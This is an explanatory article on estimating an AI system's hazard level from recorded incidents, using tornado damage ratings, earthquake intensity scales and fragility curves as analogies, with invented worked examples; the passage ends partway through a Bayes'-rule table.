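# Inferring an AI system's hazard level from the harm its incidents cause

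## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm

Inferring an AI system's hazard level from its incidents means using observed harm to estimate how dangerous the system is. An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system plays some part in harm or near harm, such as a chatbot telling a patient to take too much of a medicine. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the intergovernmental OECD, expect incident reports to help policymakers identify high-risk systems. Engineers already reason this way about natural hazards. Few tornadoes pass over a wind gauge, so surveyors estimate a tornado's wind speed from the damage to buildings in its path.

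The same hazard can cause very different amounts of harm depending on what it hits, which makes it difficult to infer the hazard level from the harm. Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale* (2006), the document behind the scale US forecasters use to rate tornadoes, gives six experts' estimates of the wind speeds at which different kinds of building fail. They expected a small barn to be totally destroyed at 112 mph, with a range of 94 to 131. A hospital, normally built of reinforced concrete, would lose its light roof decking and much of its roofing at about 114 mph. Its complete destruction would take about 210 mph (178 to 268). By these estimates, a 115 mph gust that crossed both would destroy the barn but only damage the hospital's roof. Someone who saw only the damage might well infer two different wind speeds.

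Ted Fujita, who devised the original tornado scale, came to the same view in 1992. He recognised that a wind able to damage a strong-framed house might leave a concrete building untouched or destroy a poorly built outbuilding, as Marshall, Brown-Giammanco and colleagues recount in *On the Current Revision of the Enhanced Fujita (EF) Scale*.

### The vocabulary of risk

Disaster researchers distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. It defines exposure as the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to its impact. Harm is the injury, loss or damage that actually follows. In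 the example, the wind is the hazard, and the barn and the hospital are both exposed to it but differ in vulnerability. The same wind over empty prairie would be just as strong but would harm nobody, because nobody would be exposed to it.

Risk concerns harm that has not happened yet. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, normally expressed as the probability of loss over a given period. Product-safety engineers use a compatible definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI. Guide 51 also defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) cautions that this definition suits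 road vehicles, where risk usually comes from a malfunctioning part, better than AI systems, which derive their behaviour from large amounts of data and may be hazardous without any broken part.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the disaster formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability into AI safety. In their example, the owner of a chemical plant can lower the risk from a leak by switching to less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), building far from towns (less exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Only the first makes the chemicals safer. A low accident rate at the plant could therefore reflect mild chemicals, or deadly ones in a remote place with well-protected staff.

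Hendrycks and Mazeika call their formula notional and note that the "×" only indicates that the factors interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate a numerical hazard level. For AI incidents, exposure can be a count of opportunities for harm, such as conversations, miles driven or attempted attacks. Vulnerability is then how easily a hazard of a given strength harms the people or systems exposed to it.

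### Strength at the source and effects at a place

Seismologists use two kinds of earthquake scale, and the difference matters for AI. Magnitude scales measure an earthquake's size at its source, while intensity scales measure the shaking at a particular location. The US Geological Survey's *What is the difference between earthquake magnitude and earthquake intensity?* explains that an earthquake has one magnitude, wherever it is measured, and many intensities, which vary from place to place. The United States uses the Modified Mercalli intensity scale, which is based on observable effects. These range from rattling doors, broken dishes and cracks in weak plaster at the low grades to considerably greater damage at the higher ones.

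Seismologists normally measure an earthquake's magnitude with seismographs, which did not come into modern use until about 1890. USGS notes that researchers have estimated the magnitudes of earlier earthquakes from their physical effects. So inferring source strength from local damage is an established method, at least where people know enough about the ground, the buildings and the distances.

An AI incident report resembles an earthquake intensity reading, in that it describes what happened to particular people in one place, with whatever protections they had. A system's hazard level is meant to be closer to a magnitude, which would measure how dangerous the system is in a fixed standard setting, regardless of who uses it elsewhere. The parallel is loose. An earthquake releases its energy once, and the amount does not depend on who lives nearby, whereas a chatbot responds to its user and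 may behave well with one person and badly with another, which is why the setting has to be fixed. A hazard level also makes most sense for one kind of harm at a time, since a system that is dangerous in the hands of a hacker may be safe as a source of medical advice.

### What an AI system can do and what it tends to do

How dangerous an AI system is depends on both its capability and its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A chatbot may be able to manipulate people but almost never do it. Another may have no significant dangerous capability and still cause injuries because it answers medical questions when it has no basis for an answer, a habit psychologists call ultracrepidarianism.

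Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. The standard model of a test has the chance of success rise steadily with capability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so their model multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling:

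P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system does well, and A scales the peak of the curve to 1. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15). A reckless system gambles on the $500, and an overcautious one takes the $10. The medical chatbot also has such a band, because a chatbot too reluctant to answer might withhold an urgent warning.

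Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push language models from six families toward one end or the other of four propensity scales. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. Romero and colleagues report that the benchmarks where the extra information helped included some on which half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. The relevant propensity there was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. This is good evidence that capability scores leave something out, but weaker evidence about danger, because the other three propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion and introversion, and the outcome was success on a task. Romero and colleagues have since released materials for 28 propensities, including need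 for power and Machiavellianism, but the check they report covers only the test items and did not estimate any AI system's propensity. A language model that rated the items recovered both ends of the intended band on 30.5% of them, and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

If a few lines of instruction can shift a model's tendencies, as in the prompting experiments, then the model alone has no single propensity, and a hazard level has to describe the model together with its instructions in the standard setting.

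European regulators make a similar distinction. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, lists fourteen capabilities, such as offensive hacking skill, and ten propensities, such as a tendency to "hallucinate", as possible sources of risk. A third list covers the model's surroundings, such as its tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment it may affect. The first two lists correspond roughly to hazard level, while the third mixes exposure, vulnerability and the conditions that a standard setting would have to hold fixed.

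### A second meaning of "AI hazard"

The OECD uses the word hazard differently. In the OECD definitions that Perset and colleagues set out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The listed harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's explanation of the terms, distinguishes them by whether the harm is actual or potential.

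An OECD hazard is an event, whereas a hazard level is a lasting property of a system. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the pharmacist catches it, the OECD would count the episode as an AI hazard. Engineers would call the chatbot the source of danger and the episode a near miss. One such episode gives some information about the chatbot's hazard level.

### From dangerous behaviour to a recorded incident

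Between a system's behaviour and the number of incidents in a database lie several steps, and a simple equation keeps track of them:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × dangerous behaviours per use × share that end in harm × reporting rate

The multiplication is ordinary arithmetic, because someone could in principle count every quantity in it. "Expected" means the average over chance outcomes, and the actual count in any year will vary around that average. In the equation, an incident is an event that causes actual harm.

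Suppose people ask a chatbot about doses of medicine in 10 million conversations a year (all numbers here are invented). This is the exposure. If the chatbot recommends a dose high enough to injure in one conversation in 10,000, it does so 1,000 times a year. That rate would fall if the analyst also counted conversations about recipes and homework, even though the chatbot had not changed. Most of the dangerous answers do no damage, because the user reads the leaflet, asks a pharmacist or never takes the medicine. If 2% end in harm, 20 people fall ill. This percentage depends on vulnerability and on any safeguards between the answer and the patient. An illness is recorded only if someone connects it with the chatbot and reports it. With a reporting rate of 10%, the database gains two entries.

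A count of harmful incidents is, by itself, little evidence of how hazardous a chatbot is. For example, chatbot A might work in clinics, where a nurse reads most answers before a patient acts on them and the chatbot's errors are easily mistaken for ordinary medication mistakes. Chatbot B might be a popular consumer app that journalists watch closely, with no nurse to check its answers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
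|---|---|---|
| Conversations about doses per year | 5 million | 50 million |
| Dangerous answers per conversation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dangerous answers per year | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share that end in harm | 2% | 10% |
| People harmed per year | 100 | 50 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 40% |
| Expected recorded incidents per year | 20 | 20 |

A gives dangerous answers a hundred times as often as B, but the database lists 20 incidents for each. The counts match because B has ten times the exposure, five times the share of dangerous answers that end in harm, and twice the reporting rate, which multiply to a hundred. If A replaced B in the consumer app and nothing else changed, the expected count would be 2,000.

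Rearranging the equation gives the quantity of interest:

dangerous behaviours per use = recorded incidents ÷ (exposure × share that end in harm × reporting rate)

Errors in the three divisors multiply. If an analyst knows the exposure exactly but each of the other two only to within a factor of three, their estimate of the chatbot's hazard level could be off by a factor of nine in either direction. Random variation matters much less for a count this size, since one that averages 20 typically differs from that average by four or five if the incidents occur independently.

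The four factors are also not fully separate. A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose will injure a larger share of those who follow its advice than one that recommends double, so part of the hazard is counted in the third factor rather than the second. Serious injuries are probably also recorded more often than mild ones. The second factor is the rate in one deployment, with that deployment's users and instructions. Converting it into a hazard level requires estimating what the rate would be in the standard setting.

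The count on the left-hand side is not enough to recover the second factor, because it determines only the product of all four. Someone who could learn the other three from elsewhere might be able to recover it. Tornado surveyors have this knowledge for one of the three, from experts' estimates of how each kind of building fails.

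## How tornado wind speed is estimated from damage

Tornado surveyors in the United States use the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which replaced Ted Fujita's original scale in February 2007. Fujita published the original in 1971, with six categories from F0 to F5. He chose the wind speeds first, by dividing the range between the top of the Beaufort scale for ordinary winds and the speed of sound into twelve steps. Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025), in *Where Have the EF5s Gone?*, give his formula:

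v = 6.302 × (F + 2)^1.5

Here v is the wind speed, in metres per second, at which category F begins. F1 begins at about 33 m/s (73 mph) and F5 at about 117 m/s (261 mph). Fujita then matched a description of damage to each category. His description of F5 damage included "whole frame houses tossed off foundations".

Engineers later argued that the wind speeds at the top of the Fujita scale were much too high. After an F5 tornado hit Jarrell, Texas, in 1997, Phan and Simiu suggested that F3 winds could have done the damage, because the houses were poorly attached to their foundations and the tornado exposed each one to high winds for a long time. Mehta and Carter concluded that winds of no more than 150 mph could have caused the damage from a 1998 F5 tornado in Jefferson County, Alabama.

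In March 2001, 23 users of the scale met in Grapevine, Texas, to discuss a replacement. They asked for more kinds of object to rate and a better-founded link between damage and wind speed, and insisted that the new scale preserve the historical records. Texas Tech University, which had organised the meeting, designed the new scale.

### 28 indicators and six experts

The Texas Tech team listed 28 damage indicators. Most are buildings, such as family houses, motels, schools and high-rises, and the rest are transmission lines, towers, poles and two classes of tree. For each indicator, the team listed degrees of damage, from the first visible damage to complete destruction. A family house has ten degrees and a free-standing tower has three.

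The team then assigned a wind speed to each degree of damage through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting expert judgement that earthquake researchers had used for quantities they could not measure directly. With so many objects to cover, the team lacked the resources to calculate the load at which each part of a building fails or to simulate tornado winds on a computer.

The six experts were two meteorologists, two engineers, an architect who specialised in roofs, and one person with a background in both meteorology and engineering. For each degree of damage, each expert estimated an expected wind speed, a lower bound and an upper bound. The expected speed applies to a "normal" building, one that complies with the local code, has been regularly maintained and has no obvious weak point between roof and foundation. The bounds allow for weaker or stronger buildings. These three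 numbers are a rough substitute for a fragility curve, which would give the probability of each degree of damage at every wind speed.

The six experts made their first estimates at the end of a day of training and discussion. The next morning they saw the tabulated results, discussed them, clarified the wording of some degrees of damage and went home to revise their numbers. A third round produced very few changes. The published figures are the averages of the experts' final estimates. The team ordered the degrees of damage by expected wind speed.

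The experts' estimates had settled by the third round, but the experts had seen each other's numbers by then, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be. The published bounds are also averages, so wherever the experts differed on a bound, at least one of them thought the true range extended beyond the one in the table.

### Keeping the old records comparable

To link the two scales, Texas Tech recruited a second panel, made up of six National Weather Service staff with experience of rating tornadoes. They received the new list of damage descriptions by mail and gave each one a rating on the original scale. Texas Tech replaced each rating with the middle wind speed of its category, expressed as a three-second gust, and averaged the results across the panel. It then compared these averages with the first panel's expected speeds and fitted a straight line:

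y = 0.6246x + 36.393

Here x is the wind speed on the original scale and y is the wind speed on the new one, both in mph. The two are equal at about 97 mph. Above that, the new scale assigns lower speeds, and the difference grows with wind speed. Texas Tech used the equation to convert the old category boundaries and rounded the results. For example, the old F3 began at 162 mph, which becomes 138, rounded to 136 in the final scale.

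| Category | Original scale (mph) | Result of the equation (mph) | Enhanced Fujita scale (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45–78 | 65–85 | 65–85 |
| 1 | 79–117 | 86–109 | 86–110 |
| 2 | 118–161 | 110–137 | 111–135 |
| 3 | 162–209 | 138–167 | 136–165 |
| 4 | 210–261 | 168–199 | 166–200 |
| 5 | 262–317 | 200–234 | over 200 |

A tornado recorded as F3 therefore becomes EF3, with a lower wind speed. The line fits the averages well (R² = 0.91), but individual raters sometimes disagreed by two categories. For the total destruction of a motel, three raters chose F5, one chose F4 and two chose F3.

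### Rating a house and rating a tornado

The table for one- and two-family houses shows how a rating works. The last column gives the category that contains the expected speed.

| Degree | Damage to the house | Expected (mph) | Range (mph) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First visible damage | 65 | 53–80 | EF0 |
| 2 | Loss of less than 20% of roof covering, or of siding | 79 | 63–97 | EF0 |
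| 3 | Broken glass in doors and windows | 96 | 79–114 | EF1 |
| 4 | Roof deck lifts, chimney or garage doors collapse | 97 | 81–116 | EF1 |
| 5 | Whole house shifts off its foundation | 121 | 103–141 | EF2 |
| 6 | Large sections of roof gone, most walls standing | 122 | 104–142 | EF2 |
| 7 | Exterior walls collapsed | 132 | 113–153 | EF2 |
| 8 | Most walls collapsed, except around small interior rooms | 152 | 127–178 | EF3 |
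| 9 | All walls collapsed | 170 | 142–198 | EF4 |
| 10 | Well-built house destroyed, slab swept clean | 200 | 165–220 | EF4 |

A house that has lost large sections of its roof while most of its walls still stand has degree 6 damage, so the surveyor starts with an estimate of 122 mph. The surveyor then checks the roof's construction. A weaker wind, though not one below 104 mph, was probably enough if a joint has two nails where it should have three, the wood is rotten where the roof meets the wall, or the eaves overhang by more than two feet. If the roof has metal hurricane clips, the wind was probably stronger, up to 142 mph. These adjustments can change the tornado's category, because 104 mph falls in EF1 and 142 mph in EF3.

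The surveyor corrects for the house's vulnerability, which in risk analysis means how easily it is harmed. This is possible because a description of a normal house already exists, and the remains usually show how the damaged house differed from it. Few AI incident reports include as much detail about the people or systems harmed.

In an earlier draft of the table, published in Texas Tech University's *A Recommendation for an Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF-Scale)* (2004), the worst damage to a house was "total destruction", at 170 mph with a range of 142 to 198. The 2006 revision kept those numbers for a house with all its walls down (now degree 9) and added the swept slab as a more severe degree 10, at 200 mph. Even the revised table saturates, because beyond some point a stronger wind produces no further visible damage. The table has no degree above 10, so Texas Tech acknowledges that the wind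 over a destroyed house could have exceeded the 220 mph upper bound.

A tornado's overall rating is meant to reflect its highest wind at any point in its life. Surveyors view the damage path from the air, pick several objects likely to indicate the strongest winds, and examine them on the ground. The highest-rated object sets the tornado's rating, but only if the damage immediately around it is similarly severe, so that a single badly built house doesn't inflate the rating. Poor construction across a whole town can still mislead surveyors. In 2002 the Weather Service rated a tornado at La Plata, Maryland, F4, raised it to F5, and then returned it to F4 after a structural engineer found serious flaws in all the buildings used to support the F5 rating. Many were houses that were barely attached to their foundations or not attached at all.

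Other tornadoes hit nothing that a surveyor can use. The Storm Prediction Center's *The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)* lists this among the weaknesses of the original scale, with the example of a tornado three-quarters of a mile wide that misses every structure. The Weather Service used to give some rural tornadoes a default rating of zero without a formal survey. It now rates tornadoes of unknown strength EFU, which gives no wind speed, whereas EF0 means an estimated 65 to 85 mph. Similarly, an AI system with no recorded harm may be safe, or it may never have been used where it could hurt anyone.

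### Checking the ratings against radar

Doppler radar can measure a tornado's wind without any damage, from the speed at which rain and debris move towards or away from the radar. In *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021) used data from truck-mounted radars that crews drove close to storms on the US Plains between 1995 and 2006. They analysed 120 tornadoes from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce the most intense tornadoes. For each tornado, they took the highest wind the radar observed within 500 metres of the ground and adjusted it for the radar's limited resolution and, where possible, for the part of the tornado's forward motion that the radar could not detect.

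The researchers then searched the official records for the same tornadoes by time and place, and found 82 confident matches. Location errors and incomplete records prevented some other matches, and some weak tornadoes had probably gone unreported.

The damage ratings of the 82 tornadoes averaged about 1.5 categories, or about 20 m/s (45 mph), below the radar measurements. Around four in five ratings were at least one category too low, and roughly a fifth were too low by three or more. At most 6% were too high. Default ratings of zero explain some of the gap, but it still averaged 1.2 categories among the 45 tornadoes that the Weather Service had rated 1 or higher.

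The two methods also disagree about how common violent tornadoes (EF4 and EF5) are. Radar measured violent winds in 20–25% of the 120 tornadoes, depending on which observations the researchers included. Damage ratings classified 7% of the 82 matched tornadoes as violent, and only 1% of all tornadoes the Weather Service rated in the same region and season. One small tornado that crossed very open country in rural Nebraska in May 2004 had winds of about 82 m/s (183 mph), which is EF4 strength, but its official rating was zero.

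Wurman and colleagues attribute the low ratings to a shortage of sturdy structures. Only damage to a well-engineered building can show that a wind was extreme, and most tornadoes do not damage one. If the strongest thing in a tornado's path is a small barn, its total destruction suggests a wind of at least 94 mph, the lower bound for that damage, but not how much stronger the wind was. Similarly, if an AI agent had attacked only poorly protected computer networks, its break-ins would show that it had enough skill to get into those networks, but not whether it could get into better-defended ones.

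The radar crews went out when and where forecasts favoured intense tornadoes and aimed for the more promising storms, so their sample was biased towards strong tornadoes. The Weather Service rated the crews' tornadoes higher than the rest, and Wurman and colleagues treat the difference between the 7% and the 1% as evidence of this bias. The 20–25% figure is therefore probably too high for tornadoes in general. The bias does not explain the gap of 1.2 to 1.5 categories, because that gap is between two estimates of each tornado.

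The size of that gap may still be specific to the Plains. Wurman and colleagues expect a smaller gap in the Southeast, where a tornado is more likely to hit buildings that surveyors can rate. Adding 45 mph to every damage-based estimate there would probably overcorrect. A correction factor from one AI deployment could likewise fail in another where hazardous behavior is more likely to cause harm that investigators can assess.

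Radar measurements also have errors. The finest observations capture gusts that may last less than a second, while the EF scale uses three-second gusts, and researchers are unsure how long a gust must last to break a building. But the radar also often missed the moment of greatest intensity. Even without any of the researchers' adjustments, 13–21% of the tornadoes would count as violent.

All 82 ratings also predate the Enhanced Fujita scale. Surveyors assigned them on the original scale, and Wurman and colleagues kept each category but used the new scale's wind speed for it. This lowers the typical speed of a category 3 tornado from about 185 to 150 mph and raises that of a category 0 tornado from about 61 to 76 mph. The study is good evidence that the official records understate tornado winds, but it does not directly test how surveyors use the 28 indicators.

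A later study, *Comparison of Tornado Damage Characteristics to Low-Altitude WSR-88D Radar Observations*, covers 105 tornadoes that passed close to fixed weather radars between 2011 and 2023. It uses the radar data to estimate the peak wind 15 metres above the ground and compares this with the wind speed estimated from nearby damage. The radar estimates again tended to be higher. According to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, the gap widens as tornadoes get stronger.

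According to Lyza and colleagues, that study suggests that surveys underestimate wind speeds in strong and violent tornadoes regardless of the number or type of objects in their path. If so, a shortage of sturdy buildings doesn't fully explain the underestimates, and some of the expert panel's wind speeds are probably too low. More buildings in the path would not correct that error, because surveyors would look up each one in the same table.

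The earlier criticism of Fujita's wind speeds may have contributed to the problem. The engineers asked how much wind it takes to destroy a house, and they may well have answered correctly. But a house that fails at 150 mph can look much the same after a 250 mph wind, so the wind may have been far faster than the minimum needed to cause the damage.

### Twelve years without an EF5

After the tornado at Moore, Oklahoma, in May 2013, no US tornado received an EF5 rating until one that struck in June 2025. Lyza and colleagues asked how likely such a gap would be by chance. Between 1880 and 2013, 59 of 134 years had at least one tornado in the top category, so 56% had none. If each year is independent of the others, the probability of ten such years in a row, as in 2014–2023, is 0.56^10, or about 0.3%.

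Their main explanation is that the rules changed. A well-built house swept off its foundation meant F5 on the original scale, but on the enhanced scale the same damage has an expected wind speed of 200 mph, the top of EF4. The equation put the start of EF5 at exactly 200 mph, but Texas Tech assigned 200 to EF4 when it rounded the categories, so EF5 now starts at 201. Under a strict application, surveyors can rate a swept-away house EF5 only if it was built better than the building code requires. Only four of the 28 indicators have any degree of damage with an expected speed in the EF5 range: large shopping malls, mid-rise buildings, high-rise buildings and institutional buildings such as hospitals.

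Surveyors did not apply these rules strictly at first. Nine tornadoes received EF5 ratings between 2007 and 2013, several of them based on other evidence. At Hackleburg, Alabama, in 2011, surveyors cited vehicles thrown 150 to 200 yards and debris in long rows. Only one of the dozens of homes swept away there was documented as anchored to its foundation. So the gap in EF5 ratings after 2013 reflects stricter practice as well as the table, which had been in force since 2007.

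To test the explanation, Lyza and colleagues counted every EF4 tornado with an estimated wind of 190 to 200 mph as an EF5. With that change, 55.6% of the years from 1880 to 2023 had no top-category tornado, almost exactly the earlier share.

The match is less close when measured by the number of tornadoes. From 1973 to early 2007, 0.16% of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were F5. From then until the end of 2022 the share was 0.10%, and including the relabelled tornadoes would raise it to 0.27%. Most of the excess over the old share comes from a single extreme three-day outbreak in April 2011, without which the figure is 0.17%. The researchers also chose the 10 mph margin themselves. Their analysis shows that a small change in the threshold is enough to account for the gap, but it does not rule out some contribution from chance or the weather.

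People who track AI incidents could misread a similar trend. The most severe grade might become rarer because the systems have become safer or because the graders have started to demand stronger evidence.

### The rail cars at Enderlin

The tornado that ended the gap struck near Enderlin, North Dakota, on the night of 20 June 2025 and killed three people. The Weather Service first rated it EF3 because no standard indicator supported a higher rating. Melinda Beerends, the meteorologist in charge of the local office, said in a Salina Post report (2025), "It's hard sometimes to get tornadoes to hit something." The tornado did destroy one farmstead and sweep its foundation clean, but the buildings were not properly anchored, which limited the rating there.

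South of the town, however, the tornado had hit a freight train, derailing 33 cars, including fully loaded grain hoppers of about 286,000 pounds each, and throwing an empty tanker car of about 72,000 pounds about 145 metres from the track. Rail cars are not among the 28 damage indicators. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) describes how Canadian engineers helped estimate the wind by another method. A 2024 study led by one of them, Connell Miller, had modelled how tornadoes carry large, compact objects such as vehicles. It found that when a tornado lifts such an object and carries it more than 50 metres, the winds have generally reached EF5 strength, and the tanker car had gone almost three times that distance.

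Calculations for the tipped hoppers and the thrown tankers gave an estimated wind speed of more than 210 mph. The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025), issued on 6 October, also notes that weather radar showed the storm at its strongest around the time of the derailment. The radar evidence supports the estimate without depending on the debris model.

The rail cars were in one respect better evidence of the wind speed than the house. To estimate wind speed from a destroyed house, a surveyor has to know about nails and anchor bolts that may have blown away with it. Engineers can find out a rail car's weight and shape, and the distance it travelled helps them estimate winds that would reduce any house to a bare slab. The result is still a lower bound ("greater than 210 mph"), but a much higher one than the damage to the farmstead could support. In AI, the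 closest equivalent might be an attack on a system whose defences someone had already measured.

Surveyors had used unlisted objects before. They rated a 1973 tornado at Valley Mills, Texas, F5 based on a report that it had thrown a pickup truck half a mile. Fujita rated a 1990 tornado at Plainfield, Illinois, F5 from the damage to a cornfield. He had seen corn next to buildings with F4 damage, and the corn in this field was clearly worse. He was in effect calibrating a new indicator against an established one, but the comparison could show only that the wind was stronger than F4, not how much stronger.

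The Weather Service recommends that surveyors consider such evidence but does not say how much weight to give it. It also forbids them to use mobile radar data in a final rating, even though Texas Tech had recommended radar both as a direct measurement and as a check on the experts' wind speeds. An extreme tornado in open country can therefore receive the top rating only if it hits a suitable object. If no train had been passing Enderlin that night, the official rating would probably still be EF3.

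## Working backward from a damage curve to hazard strength

Tornado surveyors have three expert estimates of wind speed for each degree of damage, while earthquake engineers have a full fragility curve, which gives the probability of damage at each strength of shaking. An analyst can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities from evidence, to estimate the strength of shaking from the observed damage. This requires assumptions that an analyst of AI incidents would also have to make.

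### The lognormal fragility curve

The most widely used form, according to GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, part of the software documentation of the Global Earthquake Model Foundation, is the lognormal curve:

P(damage at least d, given strength x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

Here x is a measure of the shaking, such as peak ground acceleration, which engineers express in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. θ is the strength of shaking at which half the buildings of this type suffer damage d or worse. β determines how gradually the curve rises. If β were close to zero, almost every building would escape this damage just below θ and suffer it just above. With β = 0.5, the chance of damage is 16% at 0.61 times θ and 84% at 1.65 times θ.

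FEMA's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024), the guide to the US government's loss-estimation software, lists values of θ and β for many types of building. For "extensive" damage, θ is 0.26 g for a low building with unreinforced masonry walls and no seismic design, and 1.28 g for a light timber-framed house built to a high seismic standard. Both have a β of 0.64. Shaking of 0.26 g therefore has a 50% chance of extensively damaging the masonry building and about a 0.6% chance of doing the same to the timber house. FEMA warns that its curves predict average damage across large groups of buildings better than damage to any one of them.

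### How the European scale grades shaking

European seismologists can estimate an earthquake's intensity from the damage without a formula. *European Macroseismic Scale 1998* (EMS-98; Grünthal, 1998) defines twelve degrees of intensity, from I (not felt) to XII (completely devastating). Surveyors first sort buildings into six vulnerability classes. Classes A, B and C correspond to typical adobe, brick and reinforced concrete buildings, respectively, and D, E and F are for increasingly earthquake-resistant structures.

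A building's material determines only its starting class. An ordinary brick building starts in class B, and a weak ground floor alone does not change that. If the building has also stood empty without maintenance for some years and has a very irregular interior, it drops to class A.

Surveyors then give each building a damage grade. For masonry, grade 1 means hairline cracks in a few walls, grade 3 means large cracks in most walls, and grade 5 means total or near-total collapse. Each degree of intensity specifies whether "few", "many" or "most" buildings of a class should have a given grade. EMS-98 defines these words only by overlapping bands on a chart, so that a small change in a percentage doesn't change the result. *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, from the Catalan geological institute (ICGC), puts them at roughly 1–15%, 15–55% and 55–100%.

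| Vulnerability class | Intensity VII | Intensity VIII | Intensity IX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 4, few grade 5 | many grade 5 |
| B | many grade 2, few grade 3 | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 4, few grade 5 |
| C | few grade 2 | many grade 2, few grade 3 | many grade 3, few grade 4 |
| D | few grade 1 | few grade 2 | many grade 2, few grade 3 |
| E | none listed | none listed | few grade 2 |

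Grade 3 damage to many buildings indicates intensity VII if they are class A, VIII if they are class B and IX if they are class C. A surveyor who put every building one class too high would usually overestimate the intensity by one degree.

Grünthal gives the example of a village with 180 masonry houses, 30 in class A and 150 in class B. Of the class A houses, 15 have grade 1 damage, 10 have grade 2 and 5 have none. Of the class B houses, 10 have grade 1 damage, 5 have grade 2 and 135 have none. The intensity is VI, because VII would require grade 3 damage to many class A houses, and no house has damage above grade 2.

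The 140 undamaged houses matter as much as the 40 damaged ones. Fifteen damaged houses would be "many" in a group of 30 but "few" in a group of 150. Historical accounts of earthquakes rarely mention how many houses survived, so researchers estimate the total from censuses and other population records. AI incident reports have the same gap when nobody knows how many people used the system without harm.

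A report of no damage also differs from a report that doesn't mention damage. If a chronicler wrote that an earthquake terrified a town but did no damage at all, the intensity was below VI. If the chronicler mentioned only the terror, Grünthal would treat the damage as unknown unless there was good reason to think the chronicler would have recorded any damage.

### From intensity to measured shaking

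Converting an intensity, which is a grade, into a physical quantity requires places with data on both. *Probabilistic Relationships between Ground‐Motion Parameters and Modified Mercalli Intensity in California* (Worden, Wald and Rhoades, 2012) uses about 200,000 intensity observations from "Did You Feel It?", a US Geological Survey system that collects reports from the public, and a comparable number of instrument readings. It matches each reading with the intensity calculated from all public responses within 2 km. These intensities are on the Modified Mercalli scale, which Grünthal considers roughly equivalent to the European one.

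USGS publishes code with the resulting equations. For all but weak shaking, the one for peak ground acceleration is:

intensity = 3.70 × log₁₀(a) − 1.60

Here a is in cm/s², and 981 cm/s² is 1 g. Intensity VII corresponds to about 0.22 g and intensity VIII to about 0.40 g, so each degree multiplies the acceleration by nearly 1.9. The scatter is larger than that, since one standard deviation, going from intensity to acceleration, is 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.2. For intensity VII, one standard deviation either side gives a range of about 0.10 to 0.48 g, and roughly a third of cases would fall outside it if the scatter is lognormal.

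Grünthal left accelerations out of the European scale in 1998 because the scatter in conversions between acceleration and intensity was so large. The scatter is still wide with 200,000 observations, so a shortage of data can hardly explain it. Places with the same peak acceleration really differ in what people observe there.

### Inverting the curve with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the fragility curve with a prior, the probability of each strength before anyone looks at the damage:

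P(strength x, given damage) = P(damage, given x) × P(x) ÷ P(damage)

P(damage) is the sum of P(damage | x) × P(x) over all possible hazard strengths x. In practice, seismologists have worked backward from damage to hazard strength. Baker and co-authors (2009) proposed a method for estimating a historical earthquake's magnitude from fragility functions and written descriptions of the damage.

The numbers in this example are invented. The shaking in a town was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 g, with prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A weak building has θ = 0.3 g and a strong one has θ = 0.6 g, both with β = 0.5. The surveyor finds one damaged building.

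| Strength of shaking | Prior | Chance of damage if weak | Probability after seeing a damaged weak building | Chance of damage if strong | Probability after seeing a damaged strong building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 60% | 21% | 29% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 0.4 g | 30% | 72% | 49% | 21% | 44% |
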